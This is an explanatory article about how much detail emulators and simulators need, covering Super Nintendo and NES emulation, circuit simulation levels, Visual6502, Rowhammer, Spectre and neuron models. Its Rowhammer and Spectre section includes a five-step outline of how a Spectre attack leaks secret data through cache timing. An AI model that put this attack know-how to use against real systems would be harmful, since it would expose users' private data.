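In level 6-1 of the Super Nintendo game *Speedy Gonzales*, the player has to hit a switch to finish. Hitting it triggers a bug that makes the game repeatedly read an address with no memory behind it until it gets a certain value. On the console, such a read returns the last value that traveled along the data wires. Eventually, a read comes directly after the console has automatically copied some settings to the video chips, which leaves the right value on the wires, and the game continues. Until bsnes reproduced this behavior, the game froze at the switch in every emulator, two or three hours in and with no way to save. To get past the switch, an emulator has to track the leftover value and time the copying correctly.

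The contents of memory at power-on are harder to copy because there is no single correct answer. These contents cause the choppy music in *Soul Blader*. Alyosha found a homebrew (hobbyist-written) version of *Wordle* for the NES that relies on memory it never filled, and it doesn't work on Alyosha's console. 100thCoin's *AccuracyCoin* lists some of the patterns that NES consoles start with, such as alternating blocks of zeros and ones, all zeros, or all ones. The memory that holds the colors started with different contents on every console 100thCoin tested, but each console started with the same contents every time.

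If an emulator always starts with its memory set to zero, a game that depends on the initial contents of memory will run either every time or never, even though on some consoles it runs only sometimes. One solution is to start with random values, as ares (2025), a descendant of higan that emulates many consoles, now does for the PlayStation's memory. In its homebrew mode the random values are the same every time, presumably so that a developer can reproduce a crash.

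### Whack-a-mole

When Near started on Super Nintendo emulation in 2004, most emulator authors fixed a failing game by changing the emulator until the game ran, without checking whether the console behaved that way. near.sh's *Edge of Emulation* (2020) calls this whack-a-mole. The change would break other games, the fixes for those would break more, and eventually one of them would break the first game again. The library had more than 3,500 titles, so nobody could retest them all after each change.

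Some developers got around this by having the emulator recognize particular games and apply fixes only to them, such as speeding up the processor. Near thought these fixes were worse. New programs don't benefit from them, the underlying error remains, and a later improvement elsewhere in the emulator can turn a fix into a bug.

Near's alternative was to measure the console first. Near wrote code for the real machine that waits for an exact cycle within a picture, performs one operation and records the result. If you run it at cycle 100, then 101, then 102 and so on, the cycle where the result changes gives you the timing. The method doesn't reach the hidden registers in the video chips, which no program can read, but it worked very well for the processors. Near once spent two weeks investigating an effect that changes the timing by about 0.001 percent at worst.

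bsnes had compromises of its own, though. In 2007 it drew every line at cycle 512 of that line because this value let the most games run. Drawing two cycles earlier broke *Battle Blaze*, and drawing four cycles later broke another game. *Uniracers* is the only commercial game known to write to the console's sprite memory (the list of moving objects) while the picture is being drawn, and on a real console the data always ends up at one odd address. Nobody knew why, so Near sent all such writes to that address. Near admitted that this was a fix for a single game in disguise, but at least the emulator treated every game the same way. By 2010, according to near.sh, the pixel renderer and a better understanding of *Uniracers* had made these workarounds unnecessary.

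In 2020 bsnes still drew most games a line at a time by default. Near found this much faster than the accurate renderer and impossible to tell apart from it in those games. Near's complaint was about how authors find out what the hardware does, so it was consistent with choosing to reproduce less of that behavior. With both renderers available, Near could compare them and find out which games needed the slower one. An author with only the line renderer can't do that, and for years nobody knew that *Air Strike Patrol* needed anything better.

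### The Nintendo 64

The case for high-level emulation is strongest with newer consoles. mGBA's developer says it is practically required to emulate modern systems at all. According to Emulation General Wiki, this is because console hardware became more complex and powerful until PCs lost the large speed advantage that instruction-by-instruction emulation needs. The wiki adds that some later consoles, notably the Xbox 360, run something close to a PC operating system, so recreating the underlying hardware would be wasteful.

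However, according to the wiki, high-level emulators tend to need a lot of adjustments for individual games. One game may run 90 percent correctly while another doesn't start at all. Developers of high-level emulators therefore also have to keep fixing problems game by game, and the Nintendo 64 shows why.

The console has a second processor, the Reality Signal Processor, that prepares graphics and sound. Each game includes a small program for it, called microcode, and loads it while running. A high-level emulator replaces the microcode with native code that does the same job, taking the game's list of objects to draw and passing them to the PC's graphics card.

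High-level emulation works well when games share microcode. Nintendo supplied standard versions that most studios used, so an emulator author who reimplements one covers many games. But a few studios, such as Factor 5, wrote their own. For those games, the author has to work out what an unfamiliar program does, possibly for only one or two titles, and until then the game may display garbled graphics or nothing. Low-level emulation avoids this problem because it runs whatever microcode the game includes.

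In the late 1990s, a player who wanted *Mario 64* on a home PC had no realistic alternative to high-level emulation. UltraHLE was fast, but Near counted only two games that worked in its one official release, and those needed many game-specific fixes. Archivists and people who want to write new microcode need low-level emulation. For any given console, the case for high-level emulation gets weaker as PCs get faster. According to Emulation General Wiki, low-level emulation is becoming possible for some machines that needed high-level emulation in the 1990s, while high-level emulation has found a new use on phones. One emulator can also use both approaches. For example, the ares release notes that announced random PlayStation memory also list speed improvements for running the Nintendo 64's own instructions and a bug fix for a small Nintendo 64 chip that ares emulates at a high level.

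### Games that only run on inaccurate emulators

Most hobbyists only have an emulator to test on, and those writing for the Super Nintendo had the same problem as NESticle's users. Near's 2011 article in Ars Technica lists four fan translations, including *Dragon Quest 1&2* and *Sailor Moon: Another Story*, whose text is invisible on a real console because the code writes to video memory while the console is drawing. Emulator authors had known about the restriction on such writes since 1997 and could have added it with one line of code, but the most popular emulator still didn't have it. Only two of the four translations had been repaired.

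The worst case involves *Super Mario World*. The fan site SMW Central offered over a thousand modified versions of the game, and in early 2011 Near reported that half of them didn't run on a real Super Nintendo. Many of their makers had used a tool called addmusic to insert new music. The console's sound chip produces echo by storing recent sound in the same memory that holds the music program. The emulator the tool's author used left this out, so the tool could set an impossibly large echo without causing problems in the emulator. On a console, the stored sound overwrites the music program and the game crashes.

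Some games and translations were written for a particular emulator and depend on its mistakes, so another emulator has to copy those mistakes to run them. Once enough people play these games, fidelity to the console becomes a drawback. Near asked who would switch to a more accurate emulator that couldn't run their favorite translations. In 2019, Near described having come around to supporting such games if they were abandoned, even though they don't run on real hardware.

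### Test programs and AccuracyCoin

A developer without a console can check an emulator using test programs written by someone who has one. Each program sets up an unusual situation on the machine and reports whether the result matches a real console's. The author first finds the right results by running the program on real hardware.

100thCoin's AccuracyCoin puts 136 such tests for the NES into a single game file, which prints PASS or FAIL for each one, with a code that identifies any error. Some tests are simple, such as checking that a program can't overwrite the cartridge's read-only memory. Others depend on single cycles. For example, after a program resets one of the audio chip's counters, a flag should still be off 29,827 cycles later and on after 29,828. Five more entries only display information, such as the contents of memory at power-on.

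Real consoles don't all produce the same results, and Alyosha's own console fails two tests. AccuracyCoin targets one revision each of the processor and the graphics chip, and several of its tests accept more than one result, for instance one for processors made before mid-1990 and one for later ones. 100thCoin has also removed a test that expected certain values in the processor at power-on, because many consoles turned out to have stray bits there, and another because several graphics chips of the targeted revision failed it.

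The highest-scoring emulators now pass every test. TriCNES, which 100thCoin also wrote, passed all 136, and AprNes (2026) passes all 138 in an April 2026 version of the suite. Alyosha's rewritten NES emulator passed 128 of 131 at one stage and later passed the whole suite. But the developers worked through the tests until their emulators passed them all, so these scores are weak evidence about emulators in general. In a forum thread titled *AccuracyCoin*, a poster said that only a handful of emulators do better than the NES Classic, Nintendo's miniature console, which runs an emulator.

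An emulator can also pass every test in a suite and still be inaccurate. AprNes passed all 136 tests and a large older suite, but it still drew the picture incorrectly in some other test programs. Its developer traced the errors to an overly coarse model of the graphics chip's timing, found it impractical to patch, and replaced the whole timing system with one based on TriCNES. The new system takes much more computing. AprNes can drop below 60 frames a second when it runs on an older version of its underlying software with its analog television simulation turned up high.

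Alyosha had a similar experience. The rewritten emulator passed every test, but a recorded run of *Batman* still went wrong on the console at the same point as before. The cause was a rare coincidence in which another part of the console pauses the processor during one particular cycle of a branch (an instruction that jumps to another part of the program). The processor then responds only to interrupts that arrive at the start of the pause, but Alyosha's emulator accepted them throughout the pause. Correcting this fixed *Batman* and a modified *Super Mario Bros. 3* that had failed for years, although *Super Mario Bros. 3* worked only when Alyosha applied the change to one type of interrupt and not the other.

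According to NESdev Wiki's *Accuracy*, nobody can measure an emulator's accuracy directly, but how well it runs programs that depend on obscure behavior is a good, though imperfect, predictor. *Batman* was in effect another such test, though nobody designed it as one.

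## Choosing a level of detail for a circuit simulation

Emulator developers rarely need to simulate anything finer than a clock cycle, but chip designers do, because a chip with the right logic can still fail when a voltage is too low or a signal arrives too late. Chip designers generally use five levels of detail.

| Level | State it keeps | Questions it answers | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|
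| Circuit (SPICE) | The voltage at every point in the circuit, changing continuously | How long does a signal take? How much power does the circuit use? Is this voltage high enough? | Billions of times slower than a circuit of a few thousand transistors |
| Switch | Each wire high, low or floating, and each transistor on or off | How does this existing chip work? What happens on a wire that nothing is driving? | About 30 times slower than a 1 MHz 6502 |
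| Gate | A 0 or 1 on every wire between gates, often with a delay for each gate | Does the design still work once it consists of real gates? | Near real time for a console as simple as *Pong* |
| Register-transfer | The value in each of the chip's internal stores at each clock tick | Does the design compute the right thing on every tick? | From about 900,000 ticks a second for a tiny processor to 900 for a large one |
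| Instruction | The memory and registers that a programmer can see | Does the software work? | Often faster than the original |

### Voltages and currents

Nearly all circuit-level simulators descend from SPICE, a program from the University of California, Berkeley. SPICE works with nodes, the points where components meet. Any current that flows into a node and doesn't flow out again changes the node's voltage V, at a rate that depends on its capacitance C (how much charge it stores per volt):

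C · dV/dt = sum of the currents flowing into the node

The currents come from a model of the transistor. In one of the simplest, a transistor that is fully on passes a current of ½ · k · (V_in − V_t)², where V_in is the voltage on its control terminal, V_t is the threshold at which it switches on, and k depends on its size and material. Because of the square, SPICE can't solve the equations directly. It guesses all the voltages a short time later, calculates the currents, corrects the guess and repeats until the voltages barely change. Then it does the same for the next moment.

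MCADCafe's *Transistor-Level Simulation*, a textbook chapter from the 1990s, shows what this is good for. It simulates an output buffer, the circuit that sends a signal off a chip. When the buffer switches, its current changes by 8 milliamps in about 2 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). That current flows through a thin supply wire with an inductance of about 10 nanohenries, and a wire's inductance turns a changing current into a voltage:

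10 nanohenries × (8 milliamps / 2 nanoseconds) = 0.04 volts

The supply voltage therefore jumps by 0.04 volts each time the buffer switches. None of the coarser levels would show this.

Simulating a circuit transistor by transistor is very slow. In *NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization*, Novkin and Amrouch (2026) simulated a circuit of 5,270 transistors that divides 16-bit numbers. With the standard transistor model, 200 nanoseconds of activity took 1,573 seconds to simulate. At that rate, one second of activity would take about 250 years. They then replaced the transistor model with a very small neural network that they had trained to reproduce it, which cut the time to 272 seconds. Loosening the simulator's error limits as well cut it to 44 seconds.

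In this circuit, the transistor equations took most of the simulation time. *Accelerating Transistor-Level Simulation of Integrated Circuits via Equivalence of RC Long-Chain Structures* (2025) instead found that solving the large system of equations that links the nodes took most of the time. Both can be true because the circuits in that paper contain long chains of resistors and capacitors, which add nodes without adding transistors.

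On a plot of the whole 200 nanoseconds, the fastest version looks identical to the slowest. The differences appear in the delays. Novkin and Amrouch also simulated a ring oscillator, a loop of 1,001 gates in which a signal circulates indefinitely. The standard model gives a period of 12,720 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and the smaller neural network gives 12,734. This 0.11 percent error has the same sign on every lap, so after about 900 laps the copy is a whole lap behind.

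### Switches, gates, registers and instructions

A switch-level simulation drops the voltages and treats each transistor as an ideal switch. Wojtowicz sets out the procedure for the 6502, which runs twice per clock tick:

1. Start with the wires that have just changed, such as the clock.
2. For each one, collect the group of wires that connect to it through transistors that are on.
3. If the group includes ground, set every wire in it to low. Failing that, if it includes the power supply or a wire with a pull-up (a component that weakly pulls a wire toward the supply voltage), set every wire to high. Otherwise set them to low.
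4. Switch on or off any transistor that one of the changed wires controls, and put the wires on either side of it on the list for the next round.
5. Repeat until the list is empty, which takes 10 to 18 rounds.

The procedure doesn't model how strongly each transistor pulls. If one transistor connects a wire to ground while another connects it to the supply, the procedure always sets the wire low, which is usually what happens on the real chip.

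Gate-level simulation replaces small clusters of transistors with the logic they carry out. It is often event-driven, meaning that when a wire changes, the program schedules an update for each gate the wire feeds, after that gate's delay. Designers use it to check a design after software has translated it into gates. Wojtowicz mentions DICE, which simulates game consoles of the 1960s and 1970s at the level of individual logic chips. On a 3 GHz PC, it could run *Pong* at close to full speed.

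At the register-transfer level, the simulation keeps only the registers, which are small stores in the chip that take in a new value at each tick, and the rules for working out each register's next value. A rule might add the input to the old total without describing how the adder works. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GSIM*, timed Verilator, a widely used open-source simulator, as it simulated several processors starting the Linux operating system. A simple processor with about 10,000 registers and pieces of logic ran at roughly 900,000 ticks a second. XiangShan, an advanced open-source processor with 6.2 million, ran at about 900. At that speed, simulating one second of a 1 GHz chip's operation would take almost 13 days. Their own simulator, GSIM, runs XiangShan about seven times faster, largely by skipping work on parts that haven't changed. In one XiangShan test, less than 5 percent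 of the design needed updating on a typical tick.

Simulation speed depends on the size of the design as much as on the level of detail. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 runs much faster than a register-transfer simulation of the larger XiangShan processor.

F35idk's *spice-cpu* allows a direct comparison between the top and the bottom of the table. It is a tiny 8-bit processor with 16 bytes of memory that runs as a SPICE simulation. It comes with an instruction-level emulator that should give exactly the same results about a million times faster. The sample program finds the greatest common divisor of 12 and 36. Simulating the voltages adds nothing for someone who only needs the answer, 12.

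### Why the voltages can be dropped

Leaving voltages out of a simulation isn't safe for every circuit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) starts with a circuit that represents the brightness of a point in a picture as a voltage between 0 and 1 volts and sends it through a chain of blocks that each copy their input. Real blocks copy slightly inaccurately. If a block puts out 0.501 volts instead of 0.500, the next one can't correct it, because 0.501 is also a valid brightness, so the errors can add up. If every block added 0.001 volts, a thousand blocks would turn black into white. A simulation of this circuit would have to include the voltages and the flaws of every block.

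Digital circuits use only two ranges of voltage, one for 0 and one for 1, with a forbidden zone in between. Their designers also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. One example is the SN7400, a 5-volt chip with four logic gates, whose limits are listed in its datasheet, Texas Instruments' *SN5400, SN54LS00, SN54S00, SN7400, SN74LS00, SN74S00* (1983).

| | For a 0 | For a 1 |
|---|---|---|
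| A gate's output is | at most 0.4 V | at least 2.4 V |
| A gate's input counts as this value | up to 0.8 V | from 2.0 V |
| Difference (the noise margin) | 0.4 V | 0.4 V |

Suppose a gate outputs a 0 at 0.4 volts, the highest voltage allowed for a 0, and interference adds 0.3 volts on the way to the next gate. The next gate receives 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0, and its own output is again within the limits, with none of the interference passed on. The same can happen at each of a thousand gates in a row, and the final answer is still right. If the interference were 0.5 volts, the next gate would receive 0.9 volts, which is in the forbidden zone, and its output would be unpredictable.

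So each gate removes disturbances of up to 0.4 volts, and a simulation that tracks only 0s and 1s loses nothing by ignoring them. The 0.04-volt jump from the output buffer is a tenth of this margin. But ten such buffers switching at once through the same supply wire could use up all of it, so designers still run SPICE on circuits like this.

Cleaning up a signal requires amplification. As the input crosses its 1.2-volt forbidden zone (0.8 to 2.0 volts), the output has to change by 2.0 volts (between 0.4 and 2.4), so somewhere in the zone the output must change faster than the input. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, resistors, capacitors and inductors can't do this, so a digital circuit needs components like transistors.

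Texas Instruments guarantees these limits only when the supply is between 4.75 and 5.25 volts, the surrounding air is between 0 and 70 degrees Celsius, and each output feeds no more than ten inputs. An output can absorb 16 milliamps and still stay below 0.4 volts, and each input it feeds can send back up to 1.6 milliamps. Fifteen inputs might well work, because a typical SN7400 puts out a 0 at 0.2 volts rather than 0.4, but Texas Instruments doesn't guarantee it.

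Sandberg and Bostrom used the computer as their example of scale separation, but computers have that separation because engineers designed it in. Nobody designed brains, so the computer is a slightly misleading example for them.

### Why the delays can be dropped

Gates also take time to respond, and the time varies. An SN7400 output typically takes 11 nanoseconds to rise, but Texas Instruments allows up to 22. Signals that take different routes through a circuit arrive at different times, so an output may pass through several wrong values before it settles on the right one.

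The clock hides this in much the same way that noise margins hide interference. A register copies its input at the tick and ignores it for the rest of the time. The flickering does no harm if it is over before the next tick. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) works through an example with these numbers:

- After a tick, a register takes up to 3 nanoseconds to put out its new value.
- The logic that uses this value takes up to 5 nanoseconds to produce a result.
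- The result has to be steady for 2 nanoseconds before the next register can reliably copy it.

The ticks must therefore be at least 10 nanoseconds apart, which allows at most 100 million ticks a second. If the logic on one chip takes 4 nanoseconds instead of 5, the registers still hold the same values at every tick. With ticks 9 nanoseconds apart, a slow chip might store a wrong value, while a faster one would still work. MIT OpenCourseWare gives roughly this explanation for why Intel sells the same processor at different speeds. Intel measures the chips and charges more for the faster ones.

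Logic can also be too fast. A register's input has to stay steady for a short time after the clock tick as well, so the next value must not arrive too early. Slowing the clock doesn't fix this, so designers sometimes add pairs of gates whose only purpose is to delay a signal.

Designers still have to check that a signal can travel the slowest route through the chip between two clock ticks. They use SPICE only to simulate each type of gate and register separately, then store the delays in a table and have another program add them up along each route. Novkin and Amrouch built such a table twice, covering 71 types under 49 combinations of input signal and load. It took 55 minutes with the standard transistor model and 7 with the larger of their two neural networks. They then used both tables to time 12 circuits, the largest with over 100,000 gates and registers, and the results never differed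 by more than about 0.11 percent. With the loose error limits that had produced such a convincing plot, some delays were off by more than 100 percent.

All of this assumes one shared clock. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, signals passing between parts with different clocks are much harder to analyze. The Super Nintendo has this problem because its audio has a separate clock.

### Visual6502

Engineers drew the layout of the 6502 by hand in the 1970s, and decades later there was no digital version to simulate. *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* (James, Silverman and Silverman, 2010) describes how the Visual6502 project recovered the circuit from the chip itself. The team photographed the chip through a microscope, stripped it down to its lowest layer and photographed it again, then traced the features of each layer as polygons. A program could then work out the netlist, the list of transistors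 and the wires between them, using simple rules about which shapes overlap. The tracing covered more than 20,000 components and contained eight errors, all of which the team found during the project.

The team also traced the video chip of the Atari 2600, an early home console, and connected the two simulated chips. Cox (2011) reports in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that real Atari games ran on the result without any debugging. That is fairly strong evidence that the netlist is right, because the games played no part in making the copy. Emulator authors who adjust their code until a game runs can't use that game as evidence.

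The first public version, released in September 2010, ran in a web browser at only about one tick per second, mostly because it also animated the chip. According to the Visual6502 wiki, a C version soon reached about 1,000 ticks per second. The current C version, *perfect6502*, runs at about 1/30 the speed of a 1 MHz chip. That is fast enough to debug an ordinary emulator by running the same program on both and looking for the first difference.

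Visual6502 has no voltages or delays, and you don't need them to understand a 6502 in normal use. In the NESdev forum thread *Transistor level emulation*, lidnariq argues that the entire point of digital design is to make it safe to ignore such details. lidnariq adds that the NES's own chips follow the rules of digital design almost everywhere, except in the sprite memory and the circuit that produces the video signal.

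### XAA, an instruction that depends on the temperature

A 6502 instruction starts with a one-byte code, so there are 256 possible codes, of which the official documentation defines 151. The rest still do something, because the chip's decoding circuits respond to whatever bits arrive. Some of the results are orderly. For example, one code loads the same value into two registers at once, and Visual6502 reproduces this behavior correctly.

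Code 8B, which programmers call XAA, is different. It involves the chip's two registers A and X and an operand, the byte that follows the code in the program. The Visual6502 wiki's *6502 Opcode 8B (XAA, ANE)* gives a formula for the new value of A:

A = (A OR magic) AND X AND operand

OR and AND combine two bytes bit by bit. OR gives 1 if either bit is 1, and AND gives 1 only if both are. "Magic" is a constant that differs between chips. Programmers write bytes as two hexadecimal digits, so 00 is eight 0s, FF is eight 1s and EE is 11101110.

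If A is 00 and both X and the operand are FF, the instruction puts the magic value into A, because 00 OR magic is magic and an AND with FF changes nothing.

| Magic | Result | Some chips that behave this way |
|---|---|---|
| FF | FF | A 6502 from 1975, and the processors of two Commodore 64s |
| EE | EE | The 6502s in two Commodore disk drive tests |
| 00 | 00 | Most of the Atari home computers tested |

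The same program therefore leaves one of three numbers in A, depending on who made the chip and when. A programmer can avoid this by setting A to FF first. FF OR any value is FF, so the magic constant has no effect and the result is X AND operand.

The differences come from the wiring. XAA makes the chip read register A and write to it at the same time, over the same internal wires, while X and the operand also act on them. Several outputs therefore drive the same wire at once, some in opposite directions, which digital circuits normally avoid. The wire usually goes low when they conflict, which explains the ANDs in the formula. But how much of A's old value survives depends on how strongly each transistor pulls. Bits 0 and 4 of A connect directly to the shared wires, while the other six pass through extra circuitry that changes their timing and strength. In EE, the only two 0s are bits 0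 and 4 (counting from the right, starting at 0), which fits this explanation.

The computer around the chip can also affect the result. In some machines, the video hardware can pause the processor to fetch picture data. If this happens during XAA, that data also gets ANDed into the result.

Even the formula fails on some chips. Testers ran all 16.8 million combinations of A, X and operand, and one Atari chip gave wrong answers for 1 to 2.7 percent of them. The same inputs sometimes gave different answers on repeated tries. The strangest chip was in an Atari 65XE. With A and X at FF and the operand at 00, the formula gives 00 for any magic value, but the chip gave 46 when cold, later 66, and 6E once warm. In binary these are 01000110, 01100110 and 01101110, so one more bit turned on at each step.

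A switch-level simulation can't predict any of this, because its switches have no strength or temperature and it settles every conflict by the same fixed rule. According to the Visual6502 wiki's *6502 Unsupported Opcodes*, the simulator always behaves as though magic were 00, and no deterministic simulator could be accurate here because real chips give different results. A SPICE model might do better, since the traced layout includes the transistor sizes, but it would also need the electrical properties of the silicon, which can only be guessed at. Even with the right values, it would copy only one chip at one temperature.

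For most purposes this doesn't matter, because programs have no good reason to use XAA. But according to the wiki, at least one did, a loader (the program that reads a game from tape) from the publisher Mastertronic. An emulator that has to run it needs a value for magic, and choosing that value means choosing which chip to copy.

Engineers have also turned the Visual6502 netlist into a version for an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections can be reconfigured. This version runs at full speed and has run *Space Invaders* on an Atari 2600 in place of the real processor. In a large test suite, it passed every test of the documented instructions but failed on 16 undocumented instructions.

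### Rowhammer and Spectre

Problems with XAA are, in a sense, the user's fault. The designers made sure that the documented instructions work the same on every chip, but nobody promised this for XAA (code 8B). In general, an abstraction holds as long as the design enforces it and the user stays within it. Two security problems in modern computers show that keeping to documented instructions isn't always enough.

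Rowhammer, which researchers described publicly in 2014, affects a computer's main memory. This memory stores bits in rows, each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away, so it has to read and rewrite every bit many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it and makes their charges leak a little faster. One read does no harm, but a program that rapidly reads the same rows hundreds of thousands of times can drain a neighboring charge so far that a 1 becomes a 0 before the next rewrite. The rewrite, which normally restores weakened charges to their correct values, then stores the wrong value at full strength, so the error persists.

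In an instruction-level model, reading one address never changes the contents of another, and operating systems depend on this to keep programs apart. In a Rowhammer attack, a program that only reads memory it is allowed to read can flip bits in memory it isn't allowed to touch, including the tables that record what each program may access. The attacker uses only ordinary instructions, and the attack works because of a flaw in the memory's design. Manufacturers had packed the rows so closely together that the hardware no longer kept them separate.

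The Spectre vulnerability, made public in January 2018, occurs even when all of a processor's results are correct. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. For example, when a program checks whether a position is inside a list before reading it, the processor may guess that the check will pass and do the read early. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, and the registers and memory look as if the read had never happened. But any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data.

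An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. Request valid positions many times, so that the processor learns to guess that the check will pass.
2. Request a position outside the list, where a secret byte is stored.
3. The processor reads the byte early and uses it to choose which of 256 entries in a table to fetch next. (The attack needs a program in which the code after the check does this.)
4. The processor notices the mistake and undoes the work, but the chosen entry is still in the cache.
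5. Time how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries. The quick one reveals the byte.

The instruction-level description is accurate for an observer who sees only values, but it doesn't cover how long operations take, so it fails for an observer who can also measure time. Programmers had assumed that a discarded read would leave no trace, but it can leave one in the timing.

An instruction-level copy of a PC has neither the Spectre nor the Rowhammer vulnerability, unless its author adds them on purpose or the computer it runs on has them. That makes it better than the original for running old software. A security researcher testing a defense against Spectre needs a copy that includes the cache and speculative execution. For testing a defense against Rowhammer, real memory chips are probably better, because the bits that flip vary from chip to chip.

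## Choosing a level of detail for a model of a neuron

The most detailed neuron models work much like a SPICE simulation, because they calculate the currents that flow between neighboring compartments of the cell and through its membrane. But while a chip designer can look up how a transistor behaves, modelers can measure only some of a neuron's properties, and they estimate the rest by adjusting the model until it matches recordings. Adding detail therefore takes more computing time and leaves more parameters to estimate.

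### Five levels

Most of the detailed models below copy the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the brain's cortex. Like most neurons, it receives signals on its dendrites, thin branches that lead to the soma, or cell body. Each row of this table also leaves out everything the rows above it leave out.

| Model | What it tracks in each neuron | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Many-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and ion channels in up to several hundred compartments | Individual molecules |
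| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley | One voltage and, in the original version, three channel variables | The cell's shape |
| Izhikevich | One voltage and one recovery variable | The separate types of ion channel |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | The cell's fatigue after firing |
| Firing-rate unit | One activity level | The timing of individual spikes |

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published their model in 1952. For a single compartment it is

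C · dV/dt = I − g_Na·m³·h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L)

As in SPICE, the voltage V changes at a rate that depends on the capacitance C and the sum of the currents. I is the current coming in, and the other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for that type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which its current stops. m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels have opened. When V rises, m rises quickly, so sodium flows in and pushes V up further, which starts the spike. Then h falls and n rises, which brings the voltage back down.

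The Izhikevich model replaces all the channels with one recovery variable, which rises when the cell fires and holds it back afterwards. A firing-rate unit has no spikes at all. Its activity h drifts toward a weighted sum of its inputs:

τ · dh/dt = −h + w₁·f(h₁) + w₂·f(h₂) + … + outside input

Here f is a simple function such as max(0, h). A unit in an ordinary artificial neural network computes the same sum, but in one step instead of gradually.

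### One spike, step by step

An integrate-and-fire model is leaky if its voltage keeps sinking back toward a resting value while incoming signals push it up. Shiu and colleagues built a model of the whole fruit fly brain from such neurons. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, rebuilt it on Intel's Loihi 2, a chip designed for networks of spiking neurons, and list its equations and values:

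dv/dt = (v₀ − v + g) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

The voltage v starts at its resting value v₀, which the model sets to 0, and the threshold is 7 millivolts. The variable g holds recent input, and a spike that arrives through one excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to it.

Suppose 200 such synapses deliver a spike at the same moment, so g jumps to 55. In each one-millisecond step, v rises by a twentieth of the difference between g and v, and g loses a fifth of its value.

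| Time (ms) | g (mV) | v (mV) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 44.0 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 4.81 |
| 3 | 28.2 | 6.33 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 7.42 |

At 4 milliseconds v has passed the threshold, so the neuron fires. Both v and g reset to 0, which discards the remaining 22.5 millivolts of input. The neuron can't fire again for 2.2 milliseconds, and its spike reaches the next neurons after 1.8 milliseconds.

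If only 100 synapses had been active, v would have peaked at about 4.3 millivolts and then decayed without causing a spike. Solving the equations exactly shows that this neuron needs at least 162 simultaneous inputs to fire. In the exact solution, the spike comes at about 4.3 milliseconds. It appears at 4 milliseconds in the table because one-millisecond steps are rather coarse. Wang and colleagues used steps of 0.1 milliseconds in their software version.

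### What each level costs

*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) cites a detailed model of part of a rat's cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, about 860 times slower than real time. Graphics processors (GPUs) have narrowed the gap. On one GPU, the simulator Jaxley (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) took 21 seconds to simulate 200 milliseconds of activity in 2,000 neurons with realistic branches and a million synapses, about 105 times slower than real time. That network has 3.92 million changing quantities. The fly model has 70 times as many neurons but only about 280,000 changing quantities, two for each neuron.

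Most of the extra computing time seems to come from the branches, not the ion channels. In *BrainFuse*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons in about 1.3 to 1.6 times the time needed for leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They achieved this partly by solving the equations less precisely, so the comparison somewhat understates the extra time the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs.

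Zanichelli and colleagues note in their 2025 report on brain emulation that one GPU can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain have run on large GPU clusters, but only with simplified neurons. At the scale of a mammal's brain, memory and the speed of the links between chips now limit simulations more than processing power does. Detail that adds more quantities to store may therefore be harder to simulate at that scale than detail that only adds arithmetic.

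### Predicting the spikes of a real neuron

*How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) describes a competition that the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility ran in 2009 to find out which models predict real spikes best. Experimenters injected a randomly varying current into a pyramidal cell and an interneuron (a neuron that usually inhibits its neighbors), repeating the same current 13 times in the pyramidal cell and 9 times in the interneuron. Entrants could fit their models to the first 38 seconds of each cell's activity, and then had to predict the timing of its spikes over the next 22 seconds.

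The score was a coincidence rate, which Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, explain in detail. A spike from the model counts as a match if it comes within 4 milliseconds of a spike from the cell that no other model spike has already matched. A model that fires at random will get some matches too, so the score subtracts them:

Γ = (N_match − N_chance) / [ ½ · (1 − N_chance/N_cell) · (N_cell + N_model) ]

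N_chance = 2Δ · N_cell · N_model / T

Here N_cell and N_model are the numbers of spikes, Δ is the 4-millisecond window and T is the length of the recording. A perfect match scores 1, and random firing scores 0 on average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell and a model each fire 100 spikes in 20 seconds and that 60 of the model's spikes match the cell's. Chance would give 0.008 × 100 × 100 / 20 = 4 matches, so the score is (60 − 4) / (0.96 × 100) = 0.58.

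The model's score of 0.58 is better than it looks, because a neuron that receives exactly the same current twice doesn't fire at exactly the same times. If 80 of its 100 spikes match between two runs, it scores only 0.79 against itself. Naud and Gerstner treat this as the ceiling for any model. Dividing 0.58 by 0.79 gives 0.74, so the model caught about 74 percent of the predictable spikes.

The ceiling isn't quite fair, however, because the score slightly favors models that respond identically every time, as Naud and Gerstner point out, even though the cell's own responses vary. An emulator that always closes a text box on the most common frame has the same advantage.

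The winner on the pyramidal cell was a leaky integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold. Each spike raises the threshold, which then falls back over 10, 50 and 200 milliseconds, so the model becomes harder to trigger when it fires quickly, as real neurons do. The entrant fixed the three decay times in advance and fitted only the size of the jump for each. The model had fewer free parameters than any other in the competition. It predicted 59.6 percent of the pyramidal cell's spikes, or 76.2 percent of the predictable ones. A plain leaky integrate-and-fire model can't get above 38 percent on the same task, so the moving threshold accounted for most of the improvement. Predictions for the interneuron came close to the maximum possible.

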